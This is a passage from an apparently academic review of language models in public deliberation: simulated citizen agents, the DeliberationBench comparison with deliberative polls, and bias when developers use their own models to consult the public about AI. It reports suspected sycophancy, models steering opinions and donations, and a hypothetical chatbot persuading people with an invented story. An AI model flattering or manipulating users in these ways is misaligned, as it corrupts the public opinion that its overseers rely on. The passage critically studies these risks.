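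The agents also seemed to take little notice of one another. When they argued for three rounds without seeing anyone else's contributions, the final shares were within nine points of those from the debates. The researchers then showed each agent the same argument against its position with different labels. Between 81% and 93% of agents changed sides when the label attributed the argument to their own previous turn. With every model, fewer changed sides when the label attributed it to another participant than when it had no label.

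Jang and colleagues found the same problem when they compared the answers of 640 simulated Koreans with the results of two national surveys on eight policy questions. A leading model was no better than chance at identifying which of two demographic groups favoured a policy more. It was right in 49 of 110 comparisons and wrong in 51, with ten ties.

Agents in the simulated discussions gave reasons, treated one another with respect and responded to earlier points. But in related experiments, groups in which no agent changed its position scored at least as well on most measures of discussion quality as groups in which many did. A thoughtful transcript is therefore no evidence that a real public would reach the same conclusions by deliberating.

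The test disadvantaged the models in some ways. Each agent had only five facts about its person, whereas the agents that Anthis and colleagues used had interviewed the people they represented. Three rounds of text are also a poor substitute for a three-day session with experts. Jang and colleagues conclude that simulated discussion may be better at revealing arguments than at predicting opinion. A developer could run a simulation before a forum to look for points that the briefing on AI agents had missed. Jang and colleagues could not test whether the simulated arguments matched those real people would raise, so the developer would still need to ask real people.

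### Whether resemblance to a deliberative poll makes influence legitimate

Millions of people already discuss public questions with chatbots, and some change their minds. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose judging this influence against deliberative polling, which people may accept as a fair way to change opinions even when they disagree about the right policy. Hewitt et al. argue that if a chatbot moves opinions in the same directions as a deliberative poll did, that is initial evidence that its influence is acceptable.

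One study took 65 proposals from four Stanford polls, including America in One Room and Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots, and assigned 4,088 Americans to talk to one of six models. Three-quarters of the participants discussed a set of the proposals, and the rest discussed travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after these conversations, both for the political questions (p = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (p = 0.01). The travel conversations had no such effect, so talking to a chatbot was not enough by itself to produce it.

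The polls and the conversations with the models differed in their effects on polarisation. The spread of opinions (the standard deviation) narrowed by 0.13 points in the polls. It widened by about 0.1 after the conversations, though not significantly more than in the travel group (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but did not change significantly after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suspect sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, but did not test this. Another possible reason is that people talking alone with a chatbot don't meet anyone with opposing views.

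The similarity in direction is weaker evidence of legitimacy than it appears. Suppose a poll made people more cautious about AI agents because they learned about hidden instructions on websites. A chatbot could make people equally cautious with an invented story about an agent that emptied somebody's account. The two shifts would match, but only the first would have improved anyone's opinion. Hewitt and colleagues accept that the causes may differ, and advise developers not to train models to do well on the comparison.

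The correlation would also stay the same if a model made its users one point more favourable to every proposal about chatbots, because all the shifts would rise equally. An evaluator should therefore look at the average shift as well.

The benchmark also inherits any faults in the polls. For example, participants in Dallas may have rejected the bond for newborns, one of the benchmark's proposals, for a good reason or merely a memorable one. A chatbot that turned people against the bond would match the poll either way. A model that gave users accurate information missing from the briefing might instead increase their support for the bond, and so appear to be a bad influence.

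Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences one at a time, especially those that would benefit the company behind the model. If a model moves people in the opposite direction from a benchmark poll, someone should find out why, but a match does not show that the model's methods were fair.

### Using models to decide how models should behave

All these uses become harder to trust when the subject is AI itself. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its agent should ask before spending money, and uses its own model to interview people, draft statements and summarise the results. The developer has trained that model to follow its current behaviour specification, which already answers the question. If that answer influences the model's questions and drafts, the developer may mistake its own rule for public opinion.

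How much harm this does depends on whether the model distorts the record of people's opinions or the opinions themselves. Suppose the public would set an agent's freedom at 3 out of 10, the current default is 7, and the model pulls every result a fifth of the way towards the default. The first consultation reports 3.8, and the developer adopts that as the new default. If people still privately think 3 is right, the next consultation reports 3.16 and the one after about 3.03, so the error fades. But if the first consultation persuades people that 3.8 is right, every later one will report 3.8. Public opinion will then match the specification, and no further survey can show that the model helped cause the match.

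The second case is a real possibility. In Hewitt and colleagues' experiment, people's ratings changed by an average of 1.30 points on questions about chatbots and 0.94 points on political questions. Some of that change is the usual noise in repeated answers, but opinions about chatbots were probably also weaker to begin with and so easier to influence.

Using another company's model would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but perhaps not the bias. Hewitt and colleagues tested six models from six developers, and all shifted opinions in much the same way. Enríquez and colleagues cite research in which language models expressed values closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. If all available models share a bias, comparing them will not reveal it. Participants may not notice it either. In experiments that Enríquez and colleagues describe, people saw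 a chatbot that agreed with them as unbiased and one that disagreed as biased, although both were equally slanted.

Repeated consultation can also skew participation towards people who view AI favourably. Among Anthis and colleagues' participants, those with more experience of AI and better opinions of it were more satisfied with all three processes. If satisfied people are more likely to return, each round will include a smaller share of people who distrust AI, whose views on how it should behave may differ most from the developer's.

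Much of the evidence comes from the AI industry. Researchers at Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, led or co-wrote the work on the Habermas Machine, the charity facilitators, guided reflection and representative agents. They published several unfavourable results, including the steering of donations and the influence of uncooperative agents, but an outside team would be better placed to decide which risks to look for.

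To find out whether an AI model has shaped what people say about AI models, an organiser needs a comparison group that forms its opinions without using one. The organiser could randomly assign some participants to human facilitators and note-takers, give everyone the same briefing and compare the answers. The Finnish trial made this comparison for software that only manages the speaking queue and the agenda. Anthis and colleagues asked about AI policy, but every discussion in their study included AI agents, so the results cannot show what the same people would have concluded without them.
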